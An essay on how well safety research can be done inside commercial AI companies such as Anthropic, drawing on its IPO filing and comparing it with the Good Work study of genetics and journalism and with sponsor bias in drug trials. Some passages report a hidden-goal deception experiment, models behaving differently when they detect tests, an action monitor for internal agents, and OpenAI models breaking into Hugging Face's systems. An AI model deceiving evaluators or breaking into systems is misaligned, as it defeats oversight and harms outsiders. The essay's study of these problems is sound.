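# Safety research inside commercial AI companies: what lets it be done well

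## What safety researchers do at an AI company, and who has a stake in it

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build those systems. The researchers draw their salary from the company whose products they examine, and they often hold equity in it (shares or share options). These companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others. They sell their models to businesses and the public, and they compete to release the next one soonest. A safety study can delay a release, so the sales team also has a stake in the research.

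Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the most detailed current picture of such a company. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and US rules require companies that do so to disclose their finances and risks. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company has also committed to about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that it cannot cancel most of those contracts. Anthropic lists slower growth as a threat to its finances, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, and its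 safety staff work in a company under that financial pressure.

### The work

The most familiar kind of safety research is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A team might put a model on an isolated computer network, give it fifty break-in tasks and count how many it completes. Developers publish these results in a system card, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model. Several also have a safety framework, their own rules on which test results require which safeguards, so a high score on the break-in tasks can in principle delay a release.

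Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers or users intend. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from July 2023, describes an early project at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, wanted to build a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard method of training on human preferences between answers and see whether the hidden goal survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that it would survive. Hubinger agreed, but he saw a problem that often arises with reassuring results in this field: if the deception vanished, the team might just not have tried hard enough to produce it.

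Other researchers build and test safeguards around models already in use. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That month it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 actions. It is harder to learn how many harmful actions got through, and this can't be worked out from the number blocked.

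Some safety researchers work on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model states something false, suppress the pattern, and check whether the false statements stop. Some people in the field think interpretability gets too much attention. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

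Models now do some of the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap the problem posed, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. Anthropic itself published the comparison, which covers only one problem.

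### Why so much of it happens inside companies

University researchers can do all these kinds of work, but they mostly lack access to the models. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size or amount of data for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can query a finished model but cannot see how the company made it, and they usually cannot use it before release. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must go into industry to work on the best models. They may overestimate the advantage, since some company employees report having little more access than academics.

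The same few companies hold most of the records of how people use the models. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, but Anthropic collected the data.

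Computing power is the second shortage. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs. That contrast somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a lot of safety research involves no training on that scale. The nine-agent project cost $18,000, which is less than many laboratory instruments but still too much for someone with no cloud budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. Plenty of capacity exists elsewhere, but academic safety researchers have little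 of it.

Pay also draws people to the companies. According to Transformer's figures, the average computer science PhD stipend in the US is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Stipends go to trainees, so the comparison reveals little about professors, but trainees are the people deciding where to start a career. People have long disagreed about whether conscientious people should take the company jobs at all.

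Developers offer outsiders some access. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes, six of them run by frontier developers, that give academics accounts, credits or computing time. Six of the ten did not state how long the access would last. In eight or nine, depending on which of two coding passes is used, the public terms did not establish a clear path from winning an award to using it. Lavinda herself was awarded a 25-seat workspace and asked her university for permission to use it, but had no substantive answer 18 days later. This is one case, and the delay was the university's. Specialist testers outside the companies also get access, which varies in how much of the model they can reach, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that public reporting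 of these terms is inconsistent.

### Who wants what from it

At Anthropic, the founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains, so they can outvote everyone who buys stock. These owners want research that lets the company keep building while keeping its reputation for caution. Anthropic maintains that building and caution go together. In a draft prospectus, described by Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the company predicted that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. It also called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

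Investors want a return, and new models bring in the revenue. Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Its value therefore depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks investors whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A frank admission of risk in the filing is weak evidence of how the company will behave, because companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can think of, partly to protect against later lawsuits.

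Staff have conflicting interests, sometimes within one person. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that in July 2026 over a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a statement warning that AI capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to control them and asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing required little of the employees, since the statement asked someone else to act. Jacob Coxon gave up more for his view when he left Anthropic that September. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, quotes his charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Those who stay may share his worry and still own equity that gains value from the next successful launch.

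Business customants want a model that does the job without leaking their data or damaging their systems, and they will pay for evidence of that. They have less patience for safeguards that block legitimate work. Their wishes carry weight because, according to The New Republic, two clients supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Individual users matter to the company partly because they help it win business clients. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", since people who like Claude at home then press for it at work. The company also admits that nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health. Users may want pleasant conversations now but, on reflection, also want research into whether such conversations do harm over a year.

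People outside the company have no contract with it and may never have chosen to use its product. Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, was in this position in 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Outsiders want early warning, even when it embarrasses the developer.

A central distinction in the Good Work study of geneticists and journalists in the 1990s was whether stakeholders wanted the same results from the work or conflicting ones. Stakeholders in AI safety research do share some goals. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could subject the whole industry to public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Research that prevents sudden, visible accidents that people can trace to a company should have support from all stakeholders.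 Support is likely to be weaker when the harm is slow or falls on strangers, or when looking for it means missing a launch date.

### How good research can fail honestly

Five questions help define the quality of safety research at an AI company. Who chooses the research question? Do researchers have enough time, computing power and access? Can they follow the method properly? Can they report an unwelcome result? Does the result change a decision? A study can fall short on any of these even if everyone involved is truthful.

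Publication review can influence which questions researchers choose to study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, mostly for how they would look, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". The source is anonymous and describes only one company, but review could deter researchers from starting a study without anyone acting in bad faith or suppressing results. Counts of published papers would show little sign of this.

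About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The company calls the estimate conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Both caveats are fair, but no one has established what share would be enough, so it is hard to tell from this figure whether safety researchers have sufficient resources.

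A safety test can fail because the model behaves differently when it is observed. Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that models may notice when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A team can run its test exactly as planned and still measure only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for reporting claims about how good AI will be was much lower than the bar for claims about its downsides. Even if every paper that passes such a review is accurate, the published papers as a whole may still be skewed towards AI's benefits. A sound, published result may also change nothing. Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release. Managers can read a careful study, weigh it against other things and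 launch anyway. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the study affected the decision unless the company said beforehand which result would stop the launch.

### A test that finds nothing

Suppose a team wants to know how often an AI agent deletes files it has no permission to touch. The team plans 3,000 independent runs, but management brings the launch forward, leaving time for only 300. The agent deletes no such files in those runs, and the team truthfully reports that it observed no failures.

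The meaning of a failure-free test depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%; any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore about 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications use 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

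The bound is 0.1% for 3,000 runs and 1% for 300. Each bound marks how high the failure rate could be without the test being likely to reveal it; the true rate may be lower, even zero. If the agent actually fails once in 200 runs, a 300-run test has about a 22% chance of finding no failures, while a 3,000-run test has less than a one-in-a-million chance. At that failure rate, if customers gave the agent a million such tasks a day, it would wrongly delete files in about 5,000 of them.

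The calculation is also valid only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand repetitions of the same ten prompts show a lot about how the agent handles those prompts, but little about how it handles others. If the agent behaves better when it detects a test, adding more runs won't make the bound valid for real use.

Whoever moved the launch date may never have heard of the rule and may have thought that shortening the test would only save time. Printing the number of runs and the bound next to the result would take one line of text. Someone would then have to decide, before the launch, whether a possible failure rate of 1% is acceptable.

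## Genetics and journalism in the 1990s

Psychologists were studying how people do careful work under commercial pressure well before today's AI companies existed. Howard Gardner, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and William Damon spent the academic year 1994–95 together at a research centre in California. Republicans had just won the US House of Representatives with a programme that favoured markets over government for almost everything. Gardner (2010) recalls in *GoodWork* that the three psychologists had no objection to markets in general but doubted that every part of life was best left to supply and demand. They set out to learn how professionals do good work when the pressure for profit is strong and little else restrains it.

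Their book *Good Work* (2001) compared genetics with journalism. According to Gardner, in *A Job Well Done*, the team started with those two fields because geneticists study the information in people's bodies and journalists supply much of the information in their minds. The book defined good work as "work of expert quality that benefits the broader society". An accountant who skilfully falsifies accounts fails the second part of that definition, and a devoted teacher whose pupils learn nothing fails the first. The team later added a third requirement, that the worker finds the work engaging. They used the term "compromised work" for work that stays within the law but undermines what a profession is for.

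### Whom they asked, and how

The researchers relied heavily on nominations. They asked "trustees", senior figures whose colleagues considered their integrity unquestioned, whom to interview. *The Empirical Basis of Good Work* (Gardner, Gregory and colleagues, 1997) describes the main sample of 60 journalists: 27 leaders of national distinction, 13 gatekeepers (people who hire, assign stories and decide whose work gets noticed) and 20 mid-level practitioners such as daily reporters.

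Interviews averaged two hours and followed a list of 22 questions. Interviewers asked what people were trying to accomplish, what got in the way, and to whom they felt responsible. They asked people to describe an incident when the right course was unclear, and asked whether there was anything legal they would refuse to do at work. They also asked geneticists about human cloning and about the conflict among profit, secrecy and sharing findings.

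Coders then sorted the contents of the transcripts into goals, obstacles, strategies and other categories. They had trouble agreeing on what kind of obstacle a journalist was describing. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the second test it ranged from 0.26 to 0.69 for the type of obstacle, and Gardner and colleagues call that part of their coding unreliable. The study is therefore better evidence that journalists felt thwarted than of how often each kind of obstacle, such as time pressure or a quarrel with management, was the cause.

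The Harvard Gazette's *The man in the mirror* puts the total at more than 100 interviews in each field, but some of the published figures are based on fewer people. *Good Work Among Dedicated Young Professionals* (Solomon, Feldman and LeLacheur, 2000) reports on 85 veteran journalists, 55 veteran geneticists, and 20 beginners from each profession.

### Four forces on a worker

*The GoodWork Project* (Barendsen, Csikszentmihalyi and colleagues, 2011) explains good and bad work by four forces. The first is workers' own standards, which they learned at home or in training. The second is the profession's code, written or not, about how to do the job. The third is the people who run the profession, such as editors and heads of laboratories, who decide what gets rewarded in practice and may not follow the code themselves. The fourth is outside rewards: pay, profit targets and public demand.

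If all four push the same way, nobody needs much courage to do good work. If they conflict, a worker may have to give up a promotion or a job to do it, and fewer people will. The original term for the first condition is "alignment", but AI researchers use that word for something else, so "converging goals" is clearer here, with "diverging goals" for the opposite.

Patricia Smith's career at *The Boston Globe* went wrong in the way this model predicts. She was a popular columnist who wrote about poignant characters, including a person with a brain tumour, and some of them did not exist. Journalism's code clearly forbids invention, but the people and incentives around her favoured it. According to Barendsen and colleagues, editors had encouraged her imaginative style without caring enough about its factual basis, and the paper's need for new readers may have made them slower to correct her.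 Smith said that nobody had warned her. She eventually resigned under pressure.

### Why geneticists were content

In the 1990s, one successful experiment could satisfy nearly everyone with a stake in genetics. Scientists wanted to make discoveries, publish them, and perhaps become famous or rich. Managers and shareholders of biotechnology companies wanted products, and the public wanted longer, healthier lives. Most of the geneticists Gardner and his colleagues interviewed spoke of a golden age, and hardly any thought of leaving. More than one said that "the only obstacles I have to face are my own personal limitations".

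Their tools were improving too. A postdoctoral researcher working on yeast told Solomon and colleagues that he could look up the exact DNA sequence of any stretch of chromosome online in five minutes, which made experiments easier to design. The time and equipment that careful research needs were becoming easier to get.

Junior scientists were less content. A doctoral student whom Barendsen and colleagues call Peter found errors in data on a public website, worked out what had gone wrong and sent a corrected set to the head of a national reporting centre, who posted the corrections without crediting or thanking him. Peter's advisers all told him not to complain, since he might need a recommendation one day. Another student told Solomon and colleagues that her advisers wanted her to publish part of an experiment even though some of the data cast doubt on the argument. She refused, saying that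 a scientist has only her reputation. In both cases the student's own supervisors discouraged good work, although everyone involved presumably wanted genetics to succeed.

### Why journalists struggled, and what they did about it

Most journalists had joined the profession to investigate important stories and report them fairly. By the late 1990s many felt that their owners had other priorities, as conglomerates bought newspapers and television stations and shareholders expected higher profits each quarter. Investigations were expensive and might find nothing, or embarrass an advertiser. Journalists also blamed the public, which they believed preferred gossip. They therefore struggled to choose their subjects, get time to pursue them and publish results that somebody powerful would dislike.

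Editors did not always take the reporters' side. In his *Nieman Reports* review, *What Does ‘Good Work’ in Journalism Look Like?*, the journalism professor James Carey summarises the book's account of editors who received executive pay and stock options and came to identify with shareholders. He calls the overall story "drearily familiar", but is glad that serious academics took journalists seriously.

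Beginners in the two professions showed a similar divide, as the figures from Solomon and colleagues show.

| | Young journalists (20) | Young geneticists (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw positive changes in their profession | 45% | 75% |
| Saw negative changes | 70% | 50% |
| Had seriously considered leaving | 35% | 10% |
| Raised ethical concerns without prompting | 75% | 30% |
| Left some responsibilities to others, or to a later stage of their career | 55% | 85% |

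The first two rows overlap because people could report both positive and negative changes. Even in a golden age, half of the young geneticists saw something getting worse, often the growing influence of business on universities.

Journalists had several ways of coping. Some set limits in advance, such as refusing to cover politicians' sex lives. Others objected afterwards and asked to move to another desk, or quietly changed a story's emphasis without repercussions. A few started new outlets, and some simply accepted what the audience wanted. Gardner and colleagues give examples of all these strategies in their coding scheme. They were most interested in those they could teach to younger people.

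Leaving was another option. Ray Suarez said he had been planning to quit the news business after an ethical fight at a commercial news programme when the non-profit broadcaster National Public Radio hired him. Carol Marin, a news anchor in Chicago, resigned on air in 1997 when her station hired the talk-show host Jerry Springer. Viewers deserted the station, and it soon announced that Springer had withdrawn. Marin had unusual leverage because she had been at the station for 19 years and the public knew her face. A young reporter who refused an assignment might just lose the job.

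One of Solomon's interviewees was in that weaker position. As a television intern, he was told to seek interviews with guests at the funeral of John F. Kennedy Jr. He argued that the station should respect the family's wish for privacy, but his superiors warned him that he would lose respect. He went, but got no interviews. Eighteen of the 20 young journalists brought up the problem of approaching grieving people unprompted.

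### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Gardner's team had no independent measure of the quality of anyone's work. It did not check geneticists' papers for errors or compare news stories with the facts, and Gardner says it never claimed to have studied proven good workers. It asked reflective professionals what good work meant and what got in the way. A geneticist who calls good work easy may face few obstacles, or may not have noticed the ones that exist.

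The figures on ethical concerns are ambiguous in the same way. Young journalists may have raised ethics more often because their profession was in trouble. But they also met every day with the people their work affected, as Solomon and colleagues point out, while geneticists spent most of their time in laboratories. One graduate student who worked on the genetics of obesity said he tried not to ask what his research would be used for: "Because that's not my job. My job is to do the science." Senior geneticists often seemed bewildered when interviewers asked to whom they felt responsible. Some had been free to do as they liked for so long that the question made little sense to them.

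Two professions are also a small sample for a general rule. Genetics and journalism differed in many ways besides how much their stakeholders agreed. Geneticists trained for seven to ten years under close supervision, while many journalists learned on the job from editors who had little time to teach. Genetics was also gaining money and prestige at a time when newspapers feared losing readers. People in a growing field tend to be cheerful, which could explain some of the contrast even if stakeholders' goals had no effect.

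Another difficulty is that the theory fits almost any result. According to the theory, converging goals make good work easier but may make people complacent. Diverging goals make it harder, yet Seider, Davis and Gardner (2007), in *Good work in psychology*, report that some professionals work better because their field is in conflict and they want to repair it. The more modest claim, that good work takes less personal sacrifice when the people with power over it want it done, is plausible. The interviews support it fairly well, though they can't establish that the resulting work is better.

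### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, as the researchers were finishing their interviews for the book, Jesse Gelsinger, who had a rare liver disorder, volunteered for a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania and died after receiving the treatment. James Wilson, who ran the laboratory, had founded a biotechnology company that helped fund the work and stood to profit if it succeeded.

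An investigation found numerous breaches of federal research rules, according to Barendsen and colleagues. They report that Wilson had withheld key safety data from regulators, who could have stopped the trial. The data concerned two monkeys that had died a year earlier after receiving the same type of virus that the researchers later gave Gelsinger. The Food and Drug Administration suspended all gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute. Barendsen and colleagues do not establish that Wilson withheld the data because of his financial interest.

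The scientist, the company and the volunteer all hoped that gene therapy would work, and the monkeys' deaths were bad news for all of them. But they shared only the goal of an eventual cure. They had different stakes in how much risk to take to reach it, and Gelsinger was the one who could die, so this was not simply a shared error hidden by shared goals. Researchers who interview people about their profession's mission will hear a lot of agreement, because few geneticists oppose curing disease, but they could easily miss a disagreement about whether to go ahead with the next patient.

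Barendsen and colleagues warn that "apparent (or superficial)" agreement can make people less sensitive to problems, and say they were surprised by how little basic researchers worried about what could go wrong. In an essay written after the attacks of September 2001, Gardner listed "a genetics experiment gone awry" among the events that might one day throw the profession into turmoil, though one had already gone awry two years earlier.

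Seider and colleagues describe the general problem as wearing too many hats. Academics are supposed to publish openly and share data, while entrepreneurs often keep their work secret. Geneticists who tried to be both were more likely to behave questionably, and some committed misconduct. They advise professionals to choose one role or the other. This is sound advice, but it leaves the decision to the person who has the most to gain from keeping both. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when a drug company pays for the trials of its own product.

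### Protecting the newsroom

Newspapers traditionally defend themselves against owners and advertisers with a separation usually called the wall. The business side sells advertising, the newsroom decides what to print, and neither interferes with the other. In the mid-1990s Mark Willes, who came from the cereal business to become publisher of the *Los Angeles Times*, promised to knock the wall down, with "a bazooka if necessary". Harvard Magazine's *Work at Its Best* describes what followed.

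In October 1999, under his successor Kathryn Downing, the paper devoted a 168-page issue of its Sunday magazine to the Staples Center, a new sports and convention venue. The issue was full of advertising, and the paper was splitting the profits with the Staples Center. Neither readers nor the editor, Michael Parks, knew about the arrangement. When it came out, journalists across the country condemned it. Downing admitted to her staff that she had misunderstood basic principles of journalism. In December the paper printed an apology. The next day it ran a long, biting analysis by its own media critic, David Shaw, who asked why readers should trust anything the paper reported about the venue.

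The wall had failed to prevent the deal, but the newsroom was still independent enough for Shaw to criticise his own employer in its own pages. It helped that the rule was simple and that journalists everywhere knew it, because they could see that a secret profit-sharing deal broke it without proving that anything in the magazine was false. Shaw's article came after the scandal was already public, though, and publishing it earlier would have been a harder test of the newsroom's independence.

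An owner who never interferes with a story can still decide that investigations cost too much, so it also matters who owns the paper and what return they expect. Gardner told the magazine that many of the best newspapers belonged to families, who might settle for a 10% annual profit where others insisted on 22%. Interviews by Gardner and colleagues likewise suggested that family papers were more flexible and open than corporate ones, though the sample was too small for a statistical test. Trust ownership removes outside shareholders altogether. Britain's *Guardian* has had this arrangement since 1936, when its owner set up the Scott Trust to protect the paper's independence, but it still has to cover its costs.

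Journalists did produce careful work in these years. Carey praises *The New York Times* for admitting errors in its coverage of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at a US weapons laboratory, and for a long series on race that was not tied to the day's news. These examples show that good journalism was possible despite conflict with owners and markets, but they don't show how common it was.

Carey mainly faults *Good Work* for ignoring the responsibilities of owners. He thinks even the most strenuous efforts by journalists will fail if owners treat press freedom as a right to guaranteed profits. He also doubts that the profession's traditions are as healthy as the book suggests. *Good Work* praises the *Washington Post* reporter Bob Woodward, for instance, but overlooks the attempt to contact members of the grand jury in the Watergate case. Carey considers that an excess that followed logically from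 journalism's ideals of independence and investigation. If he is right, a reporter could follow the profession's code, please the editors and still do harm.

### Other professions and changed conditions

The project eventually interviewed more than 1,200 people in nine fields. Few of the donors and grant-makers recognised that a grant could harm its recipients, for example by making a charity dependent or diverting it from its purpose. Philanthropy had looked like the easiest field in which to do good work, since the job is to give money to deserving causes. Barendsen and colleagues came to see a clear sense of the possible harms as one mark of a mature profession, and their geneticists, though technically skilled, had been weak on that point.

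Jeanne Nakamura, who worked on the project for a decade, reports in the volume Gardner edited that country lawyers were less tempted to compromise than lawyers in large firms with anonymous clients. She also reports Csikszentmihalyi's suggestion that good work is more likely when people deal directly with those they serve. Business leaders more often credited religion or other personal values, perhaps because business has weaker professional codes.

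The studies of young people were less encouraging. Most knew what good work was and wanted to do it, but a significant minority felt they had to succeed first. Kate, a talented high-school biologist, believed that a science competition did not give prizes for work with live animals. She experimented on mice anyway, presented the findings as a reanalysis of old data, and won an award. She later defended the deception and blamed the judges' standards. In *Good Work*, a Harvard Magazine review of the 2004 book on these studies, the law professor David Wilkins argues that professional ideals can themselves cause such trouble. Scientists who believe their only duty is to discovery have a principled reason to leave the consequences to somebody else.

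Gardner and his co-authors always said that agreement among stakeholders was temporary, and they soon had chances to apply the idea to both fields. Gardner told the Harvard Gazette in 2001 that the September attacks had given journalists "a new lease" on their purpose, but he warned that falling advertising could undo it. By 2010 he had concluded that neither the attacks nor the Iraq war had noticeably raised interest in reporting, and print journalism was struggling to survive. Genetics became less harmonious too. By 2011 Gardner and his co-authors were citing scarcer venture capital, disputes over stem cells and cloning, and disappointment that knowledge of individual genomes had not yet led to the promised treatments.

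Most of the project's remedies were for individuals. In its "mirror test", professionals ask themselves whether they are proud of the person they see each morning, and in a course for newsrooms, journalists looked for bias in their own stories. Kurak objects in *Good Work*, a review of the 2001 book, that people used to putting themselves first may carry that habit into judging themselves. In a related criticism in Gardner's 2010 volume, Carrie James, a sociologist on the project, argued that an institution's culture usually has far more influence than the motives of the people in it, so anyone who wants more good work should put considerable effort into changing the workplace.

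## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Patients, doctors, regulators and drug companies all want medicines that work. A company testing its own medicine also wants that medicine to pass, because it has paid to develop it and usually can't sell it otherwise. Companies and public bodies often test the same drugs, and most trial reports name their funders. Medicine is therefore a good place to look for sponsor bias, the tendency of research to favour whoever paid for it.

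In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison treatment, either another drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). If the trial is blinded, patients and doctors do not know who got what. Even with these safeguards, the results may still depend on who pays for the trial. According to the science news site ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, paid for alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. These numbers are small, and even if funding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in Wyeth's favour about one time in eight.

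### How a sponsor can influence a trial

A sponsor can design a trial to favour its drug by choosing a weak competitor. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Placebo trials can show whether a drug works at all, but they don't help a doctor choose between rival drugs.

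Andreas Lundh, a Danish doctor who studies sponsorship, gave ScienceNordic two examples of designs that favour a new drug. The company can test it against an older drug that is no longer the standard treatment, or against a lower dose of a rival drug. Either trial could be properly randomised and blinded, and accurately reported.

Outside doctors who lead a company's trial may have little say in its design. Industry supported 78% of randomised cancer trials between 2005 and 2009, according to *Conflict of interest in academic oncology*, and companies often decide the precise wording of the protocol, the plan a trial must follow. Academics sometimes accept design features they have doubts about because their reputations partly depend on leading trials.

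The choice of outcome measure gives a sponsor another way to favor its drug. A heart trial might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and hospital stays. The protocol should name one of these as the primary outcome, which determines whether the trial succeeds. If researchers pick it after seeing the data, a useless drug has several chances to look beneficial. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome and the same chance of looking harmful. With *k* independent outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975ᵏ, which is about 22% for ten outcomes and 40% for twenty. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the true figures are usually lower.

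Researchers may report outcomes selectively without admitting it, perhaps even to themselves. Chan and colleagues compared 274 protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s with the articles that followed. According to the James Lind Library, statistical significance partly determined which outcomes the articles reported. The investigators denied suppressing data, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

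Researchers can also choose how to analyze a trial's data. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that failed on their primary outcome. The published article pooled the trials and reported a significant benefit, using a statistical method for patients who had dropped out that many statisticians prefer but that was not the primary one for these trials. With the primary method, even the pooled data showed no significant benefit. The article did not disclose that each trial had failed until the fifth page of its results section.

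After a trial, the company may employ a medical writer to draft the journal article, including its main conclusions, or it may leave the trial unpublished. This gives it power over what outsiders read, which AI developers also have when they review their researchers' papers.

### Measuring sponsor bias

Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. Each paper in their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), compares industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

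Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions matched their results less often, so some authors probably claimed more than they had found. For side effects, the interval was 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from independent ones.

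Lisa Bero, the senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But her review rated the evidence on results as only moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

Company-funded trials are hard to compare with publicly funded ones, mainly because companies and public funders test different things. A company may drop its weak candidates early and pay for large trials only of drugs it expects to succeed. Its success rate would then be high even if every trial were fair. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Because it covers only the most cited trials, these figures could be inflated if doctors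 cite successful trials more often. Evidence from surgery is divided, with five of the 11 studies listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* finding a link between sponsorship and positive results.

It is better to compare trials that ask the same question. Nejstgaard, Laursen, Lundh and colleagues did this for 2,725 trials in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023). They calculated a ratio that falls below 1 when commercially funded trials report larger benefits than similar trials without such funding. The ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they found no clear effect overall. But some of the studies they combined had looked at whether the funder could influence the trial, not just at who paid. In those studies the ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that trials at high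 risk of such influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. The team had planned this comparison in advance but says the result needs confirmation.

The same researchers also helped build a larger database of 4,936 trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of the database. They call this result preliminary, and it isn't their main analysis.

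*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, by the economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), went further by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship. ScienceBlog reports that the length of the trial, the dose and the patients' age, sex and initial symptoms explained little of the gap. Selective publication explained more of it. Taken together, these studies probably show that payment matters mainly through the control it gives the sponsor. It is also worth asking how much control an AI company gets when it pays its auditors.

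### Why sound technique is not enough

Lundh and his colleagues also examined the usual signs of a well-run trial. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers randomised patients, concealed upcoming assignments from the people enrolling patients, or followed patients up. They also found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, as far as the standard checks could detect it. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding. The Cochrane review therefore attributes the favourable results to a bias that standard checks of method cannot explain.

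Such checks mostly assess whether researchers compared two treatments fairly. A trial can pass them even if no doctor needed that comparison, or if the company ran four other trials and published none of them. Competent, honest researchers can therefore do every step correctly and still produce evidence that misleads doctors about which drug to prescribe.

The same thing can happen across a whole field. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food. Even if every exercise study were accurate, the sponsors' products would still get less scrutiny than they deserve. An AI developer could likewise run excellent tests of the risks it already knows how to fix and give too little attention to the others.

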